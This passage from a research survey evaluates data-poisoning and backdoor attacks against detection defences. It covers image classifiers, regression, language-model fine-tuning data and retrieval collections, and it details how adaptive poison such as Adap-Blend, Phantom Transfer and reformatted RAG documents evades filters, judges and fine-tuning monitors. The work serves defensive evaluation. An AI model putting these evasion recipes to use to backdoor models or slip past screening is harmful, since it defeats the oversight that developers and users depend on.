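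| Attacker's access | Attack ignores the critic | Attack targets both networks |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 35% | 21% |
| Copies only | 32% | 21% |

The critic missed about two-thirds of the images even when the attack was not designed to evade it, so most of its failure was not due to adaptation. These figures are for a very large change to each image, 0.7 per pixel. Anani and colleagues suggest that such noisy images look obviously manipulated to a person but are so unlike the critic's training data that it fails to detect the manipulation. If so, a crude check for noise might have caught many of them.

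Adaptation mattered more for smaller changes, at least with full access. With a change of 0.3 per pixel, the combined attack left fewer than 40% of the images rejected or correctly classified, and the attacks on only one network did less damage. With the copied networks, however, ignoring the critic worked better until the change reached 0.7.

A bigger limitation is that Anani and colleagues never trained a classifier on the images that passed the critic. They showed that altered images could pass the critic and fool an existing classifier, so the images are adversarial examples but may not be effective poison. Training on such images with their correct labels can make a model more robust, as it did for the two defences that survived the attacks of Athalye and colleagues. The study gives good reason to doubt the critic, and copying the critic seems practical for an attacker who can see its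 scores.

### Stealthy poison in regression

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, did retrain the models. They studied regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a house price or the interest rate on a loan, instead of a class. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and chooses poison to maximise

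$$\alpha L-(1-\alpha)R$$

$L$ is the trained model's error on held-out data, and $R$ is an estimate of how easy the poison is to detect. Both are rescaled so that neither dominates. $R$ is lowest when the poison lies along one edge of a band around the clean model's predictions, whose width is set by the normal scatter of the data. The poison is then far enough from the predictions to bias the model without standing out. At $\alpha=1$ the attacker cares only about damage, at 0.3 stealth matters more than damage, and at 0.1 it matters much more.

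Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested three defences on linear models with four datasets, and on small neural networks with two of them. The defences were SEVER; TRIM, which repeatedly fits a model to the examples with the smallest errors and ignores the rest; and Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors and so isn't strictly a filter. The share of poison ranged from zero to 45%, a maximum far above the 3% in the Enron tests. They justify the high shares by noting that training data often comes from many identical sensors, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the others with little extra effort.

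At $\alpha=0.1$, most of the defences left the model with a larger error than it would have had with no defence. Even at $\alpha=1$, some helped only when the share of poison was below about 15%, and did harm above that. TRIM, for example, can do harm once there is enough poison to move the fitted line. The clean examples may then be farther from the line than the poison is, so TRIM discards clean examples and keeps poisoned ones.

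Even where a defence made things worse, the attack wasn't necessarily devastating. Without any defence, the stealthier attacks did less damage than the aggressive ones. The experimenters also set the defences to reject 40% of the data however much of it was poisoned. If 10% of the data is poisoned, at least three-quarters of what such a filter discards must be clean, and losing that clean data probably causes some of the harm. But that loss doesn't explain all of the harm. In an artificial example, the experimenters gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, and it still missed some once the poisoned share passed about 24%.

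This attack is designed to avoid detection, but it is static with respect to TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER because the attacker doesn't know the defence. That makes the failures more worrying, since an attacker who knew the defence could do at least as well. It also means that a defence that stops this attack could still fail against an attacker who knows it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a filter called BayesClean, which rejects examples that fall too far from a model's predictions and allows more distance when the model is less certain. It did better than most of the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, and the defender doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

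However, they tested BayesClean with the same general attack, not one designed to defeat it. BayesClean estimates its uncertainty from the poisoned data, and that uncertainty grows as poison is added. An attacker might therefore use some of the poison to widen the accepted range and the rest to exploit the wider range.

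## Attacks built to pass backdoor-sample detectors

Regression filters such as BayesClean compare an example with a model's prediction. Many detectors of backdoored images instead examine a neural network's latent representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each image just before its last layer picks a class. To evade such a detector, an attacker must influence those numbers using only training data.

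### The latent-separation assumption

In a typical backdoor attack on images, the attacker gives every triggered image the same label, the target class. If the target is "airplane", that class contains clean images, which are there because they show airplanes, and poisoned images, which are there only because they carry the trigger. Researchers had repeatedly found that these two groups form separate clusters in the network's latent representations. Qi and colleagues use the term "latent separability assumption" for the belief that this will happen.

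They offer two explanations for the clusters. The trigger has to override everything else in the image, so the network learns an unusually strong signal for it. Recognising a trigger is also a different task from recognising an airplane, so training does little to make the network represent the two kinds of image alike.

Four well-known detectors depend on the assumption. Each examines the images one labelled class at a time:

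- Spectral Signatures finds the direction $v$ along which the representations in a class vary most. It scores an image by $|\langle f(x)-\mu,\,v\rangle|$, where $f(x)$ is the image's representation and $\mu$ is the class average, and removes the highest scorers.
- Activation Clustering splits the class into two clusters and removes any cluster that holds less than 35% of the class.
- SCAn uses statistics from a small clean dataset to judge whether a class contains one group or two.
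- SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which a few extreme examples can't easily distort, to find outliers. It removes images only from the most suspicious class.

Qi and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each image, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own group (clean or poisoned) and $b$ its average distance to the other group. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Six existing attacks had average scores between 0.26 and 0.47.

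### Hiding the poison among clean images

Qi and colleagues' attacks add the trigger to a set of images but mislabel only some of them. A network that learned to call every image with the trigger an airplane would get the correctly labelled ones wrong, so it has to use both the trigger and the rest of the picture. This makes the poisoned images' representations more like those of ordinary images.

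The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, since they train the network on examples where the trigger doesn't change the label. To compensate, the attacker uses a faint, incomplete trigger in training and the full trigger at test time. The training triggers also vary from image to image, so the poisoned images are less likely to form a tight cluster.

The attack has two versions. Adap-Blend overlays a faint picture $T$ on each image $x$, producing $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha T$. In training, $\alpha$ is 0.15 and each image gets a random half of the picture's 16 pieces. At test time, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and each image gets the whole picture. Half of the altered training images keep their correct labels. Adap-Patch uses four small patches. Each training image gets one of them at 20% to 50% opacity, while each test image gets two at full opacity. Two-thirds of the altered training images keep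 their correct labels.

The attacker doesn't need to have a copy of the detector or compute its gradient. The attack targets the assumption that all four detectors share, so an attack tuned to a single detector might do better.

### What the four detectors removed

In the main experiment, each attack planted 150 payload images in CIFAR-10, meaning images that carry both the trigger and the target label. The network was a small one called ResNet-20, and the figures are averages over three runs. The first four columns of numbers give the share of payload images that each detector removed:

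| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| ISSBA (invisible trigger) | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| CL (clean-label) | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
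| TaCT (works on one source class) | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

The SPECTRE column is the best evidence that adaptation mattered, because SPECTRE stopped all six static attacks. Activation Clustering and SCAn already missed all of the ordinary Blend attack's poison, so their failure against Adap-Blend adds little evidence. Several of their scores are close to one-third or two-thirds, which suggests that they caught nearly all the poison in some of the three runs and none in the others.

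The conditions favoured the defender. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE were given the number of payload images, 150, and removed 225 images from each class they cleaned, so SPECTRE could have removed every payload image. Qi and colleagues also trained the network with and without random flips and crops, which affect the clusters, and reported whichever result was better for the detector.

Adapting the attacks to evade detectors made them less effective. Without any filter, Adap-Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for ordinary Blend. Adap-Patch's success rate fell much less, to 97.5%.

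### Which parts of the attack matter

A simpler explanation would be that 150 images are too few for SPECTRE to notice, but it caught most of the ordinary Blend attack's poison even when there were only 50 images. Removing either half of the adaptive design also made the attack much weaker:

| Version of the attack | Success without a filter | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
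| Full Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| No correctly labelled images | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| No weakened or varied triggers | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Ordinary Blend, 50 images | 69.7% | 84.0% | 8.7% |

The number of correctly labelled images also matters. With 150 payload images, SPECTRE removed 45.3% of the payload when there were 50 correctly labelled images and none when there were 200. With 200, the attack's success rate after filtering was 78.2%, higher than in the main experiment, so the published setting wasn't quite the strongest. Adding more weakened the backdoor, and with 450 its success rate without a filter was only 56.5%.

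The payload can also be too small or too large. With 50 payload images, Adap-Blend succeeded only 18.1% of the time even without a filter. As the payload approached 1,000 images, the network almost inevitably learned the trigger strongly, and both attacks became much easier to detect.

### Counting the altered images

The figure of 150 understates the poison budget. Adap-Blend also alters 150 images that keep their labels, and Adap-Patch alters 300:

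| Attack | Payload | Correctly labelled | Total altered | Share of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacks, except TaCT | 150 | 0 | 150 | 0.3% |
| Adap-Blend | 150 | 150 | 300 | 0.6% |
| Adap-Patch | 150 | 300 | 450 | 0.9% |

Qi and colleagues count only the payload in the detection rate, because the correctly labelled images can't plant a backdoor by themselves. That is sensible, since the backdoor is stronger without those images and a filter that removed only them would probably help the attacker. But the attacker still has to get all 300 or 450 altered images into the dataset, so the budget should count all of them.

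The larger budget doesn't explain the result. When Qi and colleagues gave each static attack 300 altered images, SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poison. They didn't repeat the comparison with 450 images, but when they tested Adap-Patch's patches without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the payload.

### The same attack on another network

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, ran the attacks again with a larger network, ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters to ResNet-20's 270,000. The table combines SPECTRE's detection rates from the two papers, on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic signs of GTSRB:

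| Network | Dataset | Ordinary Blend | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-20 | GTSRB | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-18 | GTSRB | 98.7% | 0% |

With ResNet-18, the larger network, SPECTRE caught most of Adap-Blend's poison on CIFAR-10, and attack success fell to 3.9%. It also caught 77.8% of Adap-Patch's poison. Qi and colleagues note that ResNet-18 separates poisoned from clean images much more clearly. But SPECTRE also discarded more clean images in these runs, 2.0% compared with 0.5%, so the network may not account for the whole improvement.

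On GTSRB, the pattern was reversed. With ResNet-20, SPECTRE missed even the ordinary attack, so its failure against the adaptive attack doesn't show that the adaptation helped. With ResNet-18, it caught the ordinary attack and missed the adaptive one completely.

The attack's settings in the CIFAR-10 result come from experiments on a different network, so the result may not justify a defender's choice of ResNet-18. An attacker who expected ResNet-18 could use fainter triggers or more images with correct labels. An adaptive test of the new combination would have to try those changes.

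### When the attacker trains the model

Some attacks train the model directly to hide its backdoor from latent-space detectors. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) uses a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish clean from triggered inputs by their latent representations. The attacker trains the main model to perform its task, respond to the trigger, and produce representations that the discriminator can't tell apart.

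This attack requires control of the training process, so it tests whether someone who supplies a finished model can hide a backdoor in it, not whether poisoned data can get past a filter. It shows that a backdoored network needn't separate the two populations, but it is still an open question whether poisoned data alone can make ordinary training produce such a network. Even for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, Qi and colleagues found a difference between the two populations when they fitted a dividing line using knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't have.

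### Confusion Training and a reused test

The ResNet-18 paper also introduced a new detector, Confusion Training, which doesn't wait for clusters to appear. The defender starts with a small set of clean images, 2,000 in the main tests, and trains a network on two kinds of batch at once. One comes from the suspect dataset. The other contains clean images with random wrong labels, which change at every step. If $\ell_{\text{suspect}}$ and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ are the losses on the two batches, the network minimises

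$$\frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}}+(\lambda-1)\,\ell_{\text{wrong}}}{\lambda}$$

with $\lambda$ large enough for the wrong labels to dominate. The network loses the normal connection between a picture's content and its label, but nothing in the wrongly labelled batch contradicts the trigger. The images whose given labels it can still predict are therefore the suspicious ones.

On CIFAR-10, Confusion Training removed 96.2% of Adap-Blend's payload and 96.0% of Adap-Patch's, with false-positive rates of about 3%. Attack success fell to about 2% or less. These are good results, since both attacks had defeated earlier detectors. But neither attack was designed for a detector that scrambles labels, so they are static tests of Confusion Training.

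Qi and colleagues considered how an informed attacker would respond to their detector. Confusion Training works only if the network can still learn the trigger after losing the normal link between content and label, so an attacker should make the backdoor depend on content or avoid conspicuous triggers. To represent these strategies, they chose two attacks from earlier work, one that shifts every triggered image to the next class and one that uses rotation as the trigger. The detector removed 86.6% and 83.6% of the poison, and attack success after retraining was below 8%. An adaptive test requires this kind of reasoning, but they didn't optimise either attack against the detector, and they acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may exist.

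In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested Confusion Training against Narcissus, an existing clean-label attack that optimises its trigger to resemble the features of the target class. Confusion Training removed none of the 25 poisoned images, and the backdoor worked 100% of the time. Qi and colleagues had already identified Confusion Training's weakness against triggers that are hard to separate from content, as the Narcissus trigger is, but had tested it with milder attacks.

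### A new attack on ASSET

Pan and colleagues' own detector, ASSET, also starts from a small clean set but doesn't need it to be labeled. The defender trains a network to lower a loss on the clean set while raising a similar loss on the suspect data. These two effects roughly cancel for clean images in the suspect data, but only the second applies to poisoned images, so their loss ends up high. An inner step first picks out likely poison, which helps when poison is rare.

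Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector must exist. If clean and poisoned images come from distributions $P_c$ and $P_p$, the lowest possible average error in telling them apart is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_c,P_p)\bigr)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if no poisoned image could occur naturally. The error is then zero. However, the perfect detector depends on $P_p$, which the attacker chooses and the defender doesn't know. The argument therefore offers little reassurance about an adaptive attacker.

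The ASSET paper tests its detector against a new attack designed to evade it, but not against Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch. The attacker fits ASSET to a poisoned dataset, then adjusts each poisoned image in 100 gradient steps so that the fitted detector gives it a low loss. The defender then refits ASSET to the altered dataset. In one test the attacker knew the data and every network architecture, and in another the defender used different architectures from the attacker's.

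| Original attack | ASSET detection: static | Adapted, full knowledge | Adapted, different architectures | Full knowledge: success without filter | Full knowledge: success after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 60.6% | 99.7% | 93.1% | 58.3% |
| Label-Consistent | 96.2% | 41.4% | 98.6% | 95.6% | 20.3% |
| ISSBA | 95.6% | 80.6% | 90.6% | 84.1% | 22.5% |
| WaNet | 90.7% | 65.3% | 83.4% | 41.2% | 11.4% |
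| Narcissus | 92.0% | 36.0% | 100% | 25.3% | 5.5% |

ASSET detected 99.5% of BadNets samples, but an attacker with full knowledge more than halved the filter's benefit. The attacker lost most of this gain when the architecture was unknown, although against another attack, Sleeper Agent, the detector also discarded 47.1% of the clean images. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping the architecture secret reduces the risk, but they tested only one pair of networks, and an attacker could design poison against several at once.

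The attack was probably weaker than it could have been. Its objective rewards a low detector score but not a working backdoor, and the added noise damaged some triggers. Narcissus, for example, succeeded 99.7% of the time before adaptation and 25.3% afterwards, with no filter in either case. The attacker also optimised against a detector that the defender then refitted. A stronger test would include the backdoor's success in the objective and refit the detector repeatedly during the search.

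Pan and colleagues added a step that uses the removed images to make the trained model unlearn the backdoor. This cut the attack success rate to below 4% in every full-knowledge test. In the Label-Consistent case, however, ASSET had flagged 37.3% of the clean images, and unlearning them reduced clean accuracy to 71.2%.

### The clean set as a target

Both Confusion Training and ASSET assume that the defender has clean data, and a little poison in that data can weaken detection. One poisoned image among ASSET's 1,000 supposedly clean ones lowered its detection of BadNets to 85.4%, and ten made it ineffective. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found an even more fragile detector, whose detection rate fell from 99.95% to 3.11% when one of its 100 supposedly clean images was poisoned.

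META-SIFT tries to select a clean subset from the poisoned dataset. It looks for a split in which a model trained on one part performs badly on the other, because a model trained on clean data should predict poisoned samples poorly. On CIFAR-10, it selected 1,000 poison-free images in each of twelve attack settings. These settings all used earlier attacks and did not include Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch.

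Attacks that include correctly labelled images with a faint trigger would be worth trying. A model trained on clean data would probably classify these images correctly, so META-SIFT might accept some as clean. Confusion Training would then give them random labels, which could weaken the connection it uses to find the payload. Experiments would need to test whether enough of these images get through to matter.

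### Newer defences

By 2025, researchers were writing about "adaptive attacks" as a category. *TED-LaST* (2025) lists ways that such attacks can evade SCAn and two detectors that don't use clusters. These attacks still count as static when tested against detectors they weren't designed for.

Some newer tests include attacks designed to defeat the defence being tested. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes a detector that compares the suspect model with CLIP, a public model trained on captioned images. In the main experiments, the attacker does not know about the defence, but an appendix adds two attacks by someone with complete knowledge of it. One mixes features from different classes to make CLIP's predictions ambiguous.

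Many poisoned images in these tests fell outside the region the detector flags. These mostly had weak triggers, but weak triggers can still do harm. Adap-Blend uses them in training to plant a backdoor that the full trigger later activates. Both new attacks also used a poison rate of 5%, over eight times the total share of the data that Adap-Blend manipulates. Stealthier attacks might need a much lower poison rate.

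*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a training method instead of a filter, but its adaptive test is relevant. The defence relies on networks learning poisoned images faster than clean ones, so the adaptive attack optimises the trigger on a surrogate model to slow that learning down. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence, which confirms that the backdoor works, and 0% of the time with it. To interpret the 0%, a tester also needs to measure whether the defender's network learned the poison more slowly, because otherwise the attack did not test the assumption it was designed to break.

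*RPP* (2026) proposes a certified detector to escape the "cat-and-mouse dynamic" between attacks and unproven defences. Pichler and colleagues proved that no practical guarantee can cover every possible backdoor in images, so the value of any such certificate depends on which attacks it covers.

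## Tests on language-model training data, including defenders told how the attack works

Developers often fine-tune language models on thousands of prompts paired with answers. These examples have no fixed set of classes, so a detector can't search one class at a time, as most image detectors do. Some text detectors flag examples containing words that are far more common in the suspect dataset than in a reference text. Others turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for outliers or clusters. In a newer approach, another language model, called a judge, reads each example and decides whether to keep it.

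The harm can also be harder to locate in text than in a backdoored image, which contains a trigger even if people can't see it. A set of short, correct answers to everyday questions may change the opinions expressed by a model trained on all of them, even if no single answer contains anything wrong.

### Telling the defender how the attack works

An adaptive test gives extra information to the attacker, while an oracle test gives it to the defender. Judges work well in oracle tests because the tester can describe the attack to them in plain words. If a filter fails even with a full description, a real defender using the same filter with less information will probably fail too. Success is less informative because real defenders rarely have such a description.

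In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues ran oracle tests on an attack that uses harmless-looking training answers. Together, the answers carry a faint preference for a chosen person, country or religion, and a model trained on them picks up that preference. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. For each target, they trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma-3. They asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country, and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers named it 0.25% of the time.

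In the basic setting, the defender suspects poisoning but doesn't know the method or the target. The word-frequency filter compares the suspect data with a standard public dataset. The judge reads up to 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes, and removes every example that matches any of them. In the oracle setting, the word-frequency filter compares the suspect data with a clean version of the same dataset, so the poison is the only difference. The judge receives the target, the method, the name of the model that wrote the poison, and examples of what to look for.

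Another defence uses a language model to paraphrase every answer. This keeps every example but might destroy a signal that depends on exact wording. As a control, the researchers removed 10% of the examples at random.

The table shows results for poison written by Gemma-3. Ranges cover the four targets, and attack success is an average over the 16 combinations of target and model.

| Defence | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed | Attack success |
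|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | Not reported | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% | 53% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | Not reported | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | None | None | 36% |

No filter removed more than 6% of the poison. The researchers had set the word-frequency filter to remove about 5% of clean text, and it removed about 5% of the poison, which is no better than removing text at random. The basic judge removed a larger share of clean examples than of poisoned ones. The oracle judge removed 5.8% of the poison from the UK dataset, but that may be no better than chance, since its false-positive rate on the same kind of clean data isn't available.

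The random-removal control also shows how much the results vary between training runs. Attack success was slightly higher after random removal than with no defence, and for one model trained on the Stalin data it rose from 2% to 35%. Someone who tested only that combination might have concluded that deleting random examples strengthens the attack. Only paraphrasing clearly reduced attack success compared with random removal, but the attack still worked more than a third of the time. The oracle judge's 48% could be a small benefit or noise.

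The test was also harder for the judge than for the other filters. Before the experiments, the attackers had screened their poison using the same judge model and a description of the attack, and had discarded anything it rated as suspicious. This screening made the attack adaptive against that judge and partly explains the low detection rate. A judge built on a different model might do better. The attack was closer to static for the word-frequency filter.

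Draganov and colleagues gave another defence even more help by training a classifier on real poison for all four targets. The defence removed anything the classifier didn't label as clean. The classifier was weak, with 30% to 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. In tests on GPT-4.1 Mini, the defence completely stopped the Stalin attack, whose poison the classifier recognised best, but attack success was still 34% for Catholicism, 56% for Reagan and 36% for the UK.

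Those three figures are lower than the 66%, 76% and 46% without a defence, but the removal of poisoned examples may not explain the whole drop. The classifier left between 4,266 and 11,965 examples to train on, and a smaller training set might weaken the attack by itself. A fair control would remove the same number of examples at random, as Yang and colleagues did for images, instead of a fixed 10%.

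### Checks that the filters work elsewhere

A filter that catches almost nothing may be broken. To rule this out, Draganov and colleagues ran their filters on attacks from earlier work. On a backdoor whose trigger is a strange made-up word, both basic filters caught every poisoned example. The word-frequency filter had no false positives, and the judge's false-positive rate was 6%. On a dataset designed to make a model adopt Hitler's persona, both oracle filters caught every poisoned example with almost no false positives. On a dataset about Israeli dishes, the oracle judge caught every poisoned example, but the oracle word-frequency filter caught none.

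These results make it unlikely that faulty filters caused the failures. They are weaker evidence that the filters are good, because word-frequency filters are designed to find odd words repeated through a dataset.

The remaining controls came from Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*. They studied a customer who uploads training data to a company's fine-tuning service to get a model that breaks the company's rules. The company screens the data, usually one example at a time. They argue that this kind of screening can't work reliably, because language models give varied but equally ordinary answers to the same kind of request, and an attacker can encode information in the choice between those answers. The pattern exists only across many examples. The original model might have written each one for an honest customer, so a filter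 strict enough to reject it would also reject honest customers' data.

In their experiments, the attack passed the checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It also got past a stricter monitor they had built, though that monitor caught earlier attacks that relied on ciphers and other odd text.

The oracle judge's results in *Phantom Transfer* seem to contradict them. The judge removed all 1,035 poisoned examples in each of two reconstructed versions of the attack, and kept all 1,035 ordinary examples. But it had the attacker's code, which a real attacker could keep secret or change. The ordinary examples also put their questions in a different format, so the judge could have separated the two groups by format alone. A harder control would include honest examples in the same format as the poison, which Davies and colleagues expect a filter to confuse with poisoned ones.

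### A dataset with no clean examples

*Phantom Transfer* tested Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and a general outlier detector on embeddings of the text, and attack success on GPT-4.1 Mini stayed between 30% and 82%. These methods look for an unusual group among mostly clean examples, but every example in the paper's main datasets was poisoned. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would find a small amount of poisoned text in an ordinary dataset.

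The problem affects the other filters too, because the attack depends on the share of poison and not on the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. (Souly and colleagues found the reverse for their backdoors, which needed a nearly constant number.)

Suppose a filter removes 90% of the poison and 5% of the clean data. In a dataset of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, it would reduce the share of poison from 50% to about 10%. If every example is poisoned, the share stays at 100% however good the filter is. The filter could still help by removing the most potent examples, as the classifier may have done with Stalin, but it couldn't lower the share of poison. The low detection rates are therefore better evidence against the filters than the high attack success rates are.

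Other studies report conflicting effects of diluting this kind of poison. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that adding clean answers weakens the *Phantom Transfer* attack, and that the attack is weaker when the defender updates all of a model's parameters instead of training a small add-on. But *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. Testers should vary the share and the number of poisoned examples separately, because neither can safely substitute for the other.

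Draganov and colleagues tested one half-poisoned dataset, with 25,000 poisoned examples and 25,000 clean ones. The poison was meant to create a backdoor that made the model favour Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing. This answers the objection for those two defences, since a judge that could recognise the poison would have lowered its share of the data. The reported results don't include the cluster-based methods, and half is still more poison than the small minority those methods usually face.

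*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested detectors on data with a large clean majority, though it studied a different attack, which aims to extract private training data. It mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and tried three anomaly detectors and a judge. The best F1 score was 0.378, and even that detector missed most of the poisoned examples. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned, and a perfect score is 1.) Cluster-based filters might therefore also have failed against *Phantom Transfer* in a fairer test, but confirming this would require running one.

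### Looking at the whole dataset, or at the model

A poisoned dataset may be detectable as a whole even when no single example reveals the attack. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that simple text embeddings can reveal which topic a poisoned dataset favours, even without a list of candidate topics. A defender could use this to reject or investigate a dataset, though it doesn't show which examples to delete. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents similar hidden transfer without harming the model's performance on its task. How much either method helps will depend on whether an attacker who knows about it can mask the signal.

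The defender can also examine the model after training. Draganov and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. Petri, an automated system in which one language model interrogates another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing is or where its loyalties lie, worked much better. A judge that read the answers reported a problem in every test of the four poisoned models, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model.

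However, the judge often couldn't say what was wrong. It identified the attack as a steered opinion in 60% of tests on one model and in none on another. Direct questions were also much less reliable against the backdoored models. The judge reported a problem in 80% of tests on Gemma-3 but in 20% or fewer on the other three, compared with 10% on the clean model. Low detection rates would be expected if the backdoor worked as intended, because the questions didn't contain the trigger.

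All these comparisons use the same clean model, a version of Gemma-3, so some of the difference between it and the poisoned versions of GPT-4.1 or OLMo-2 could come from the base models rather than the poisoning. Each poisoned model needs its own clean counterpart, trained on the same prompts with clean answers in the same style.

### A summarisation filter against its own designers

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) defend models that summarise documents and attack their own defence. Their filter estimates how much each training example affected the trained model's behaviour on 1,000 clean documents, and treats the most influential 20% as suspects. It then flags suspects whose summaries reverse the document's sentiment, add abusive language, change facts or introduce bias against a group. The defender adjusts the trained model to undo the effect of the flagged examples.

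This detector relies on poison being unusually influential, so an informed attacker would try to reduce the poison's influence. Thota and Nilizadeh spread their poison across high, medium and low levels of influence. With 10% of the data poisoned, recall (the detection rate) fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, averaged over nine models and six datasets.

A fall of 17 percentage points is surprisingly small. The filter can flag only data in the top 20%, and if the poison had really been spread evenly, only about a fifth of it would have been there. Even in the static tests, the paper reports that less than 90% of the poison was in the top 20%, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 90.4%. The recall figures may count only the poison that reached the second stage. In that case, the filter may have caught as little as 15% of all the poison in the adaptive test (73.8% of a fifth). Alternatively, the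 poison may not have stayed evenly spread once the model had trained on it.

The attack may also have been weak, since examples with low influence by definition have less effect on the model. The results table gives precision, recall and the share of poisoned behaviour that the defence removed, but not how much harm the rearranged poison did without the defence. The share removed under adaptive attack also differs between the introduction (78% to 82%) and the table (89% to 91%).

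In their other adaptive attack on the training data, Thota and Nilizadeh combined all four kinds of harm in one dataset, and the filter's recall was 85.9%. But the filter checks for each harm separately and flags any example that fails a check, so combining them could make the poison easier to catch. An attacker who had read the paper would more likely choose a kind of harm that none of the checks covers. Thota and Nilizadeh acknowledge that future attacks may require new checks.

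### An attack that only changed the formatting

The second self-test is in *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which screens the documents a language model looks up when it answers a question. Nobody trains on these documents, but the defender's task is similar because an attacker can plant false ones in the collection. The first stage of the defence blocks suspicious documents, the second ranks the rest by how trustworthy they seem, and the third has three language models from different companies answer the question and vote.

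They tested it on 100 questions, each with five planted documents taken unchanged from an earlier attack. They then made two small changes to the documents' formatting without rewriting the false text.

| Question set | Attack | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Static | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Static | 89% | 10% |
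| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86% | 85% |

The first stage blocked none of the 500 adapted documents for Natural Questions, and the defence as a whole made things worse on that question set. The second stage ranked poisoned documents above clean ones because the poisoned ones were consistent with each other, and the third sometimes discarded the clean document when the vote was split. Using three models didn't help much, since all three read the same documents. When all five documents were poisoned, the models agreed almost completely and gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time.

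Adapting the attack reduced its success on Natural Questions from 79% to 56% even without a defence. With the defence, the adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time, so the defence provided no protection against it. If Mohanty and colleagues had compared the 62% only with the original 79%, the defence would have seemed to provide some protection.

They call their attacker "adaptive but minimal" because it knew one fact about the first stage and did no optimisation, and they say their results don't establish the worst case. A weak attack is enough to show that a defence fails, so this limitation would be serious only if the defence had survived.

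### Who should build the attack

The designers of a defence have advantages in attacking it because they know how it works and can inspect every intermediate score. Mohanty and colleagues found the problem with their defence by recording what each stage did with each document. Nearly all the protection came from one check in the first stage, which gave every poisoned document a score of exactly 0.5. That happened to be the threshold for blocking.

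But designers also have a reason to stop attacking their own defence early, because a failed attack makes it look better. Even designers who make an honest effort may miss a weakness that they overlooked when building the defence. The developers' own adaptive tests had missed weaknesses in most of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-attacked.

Self-tests are therefore most convincing when their results go against the designers' interests, so the failure of *TriShieldRAG* is strong evidence. The 73.8% recall in the summarisation study is best treated as optimistic, since a more determined attacker could use the same method or find a better one.

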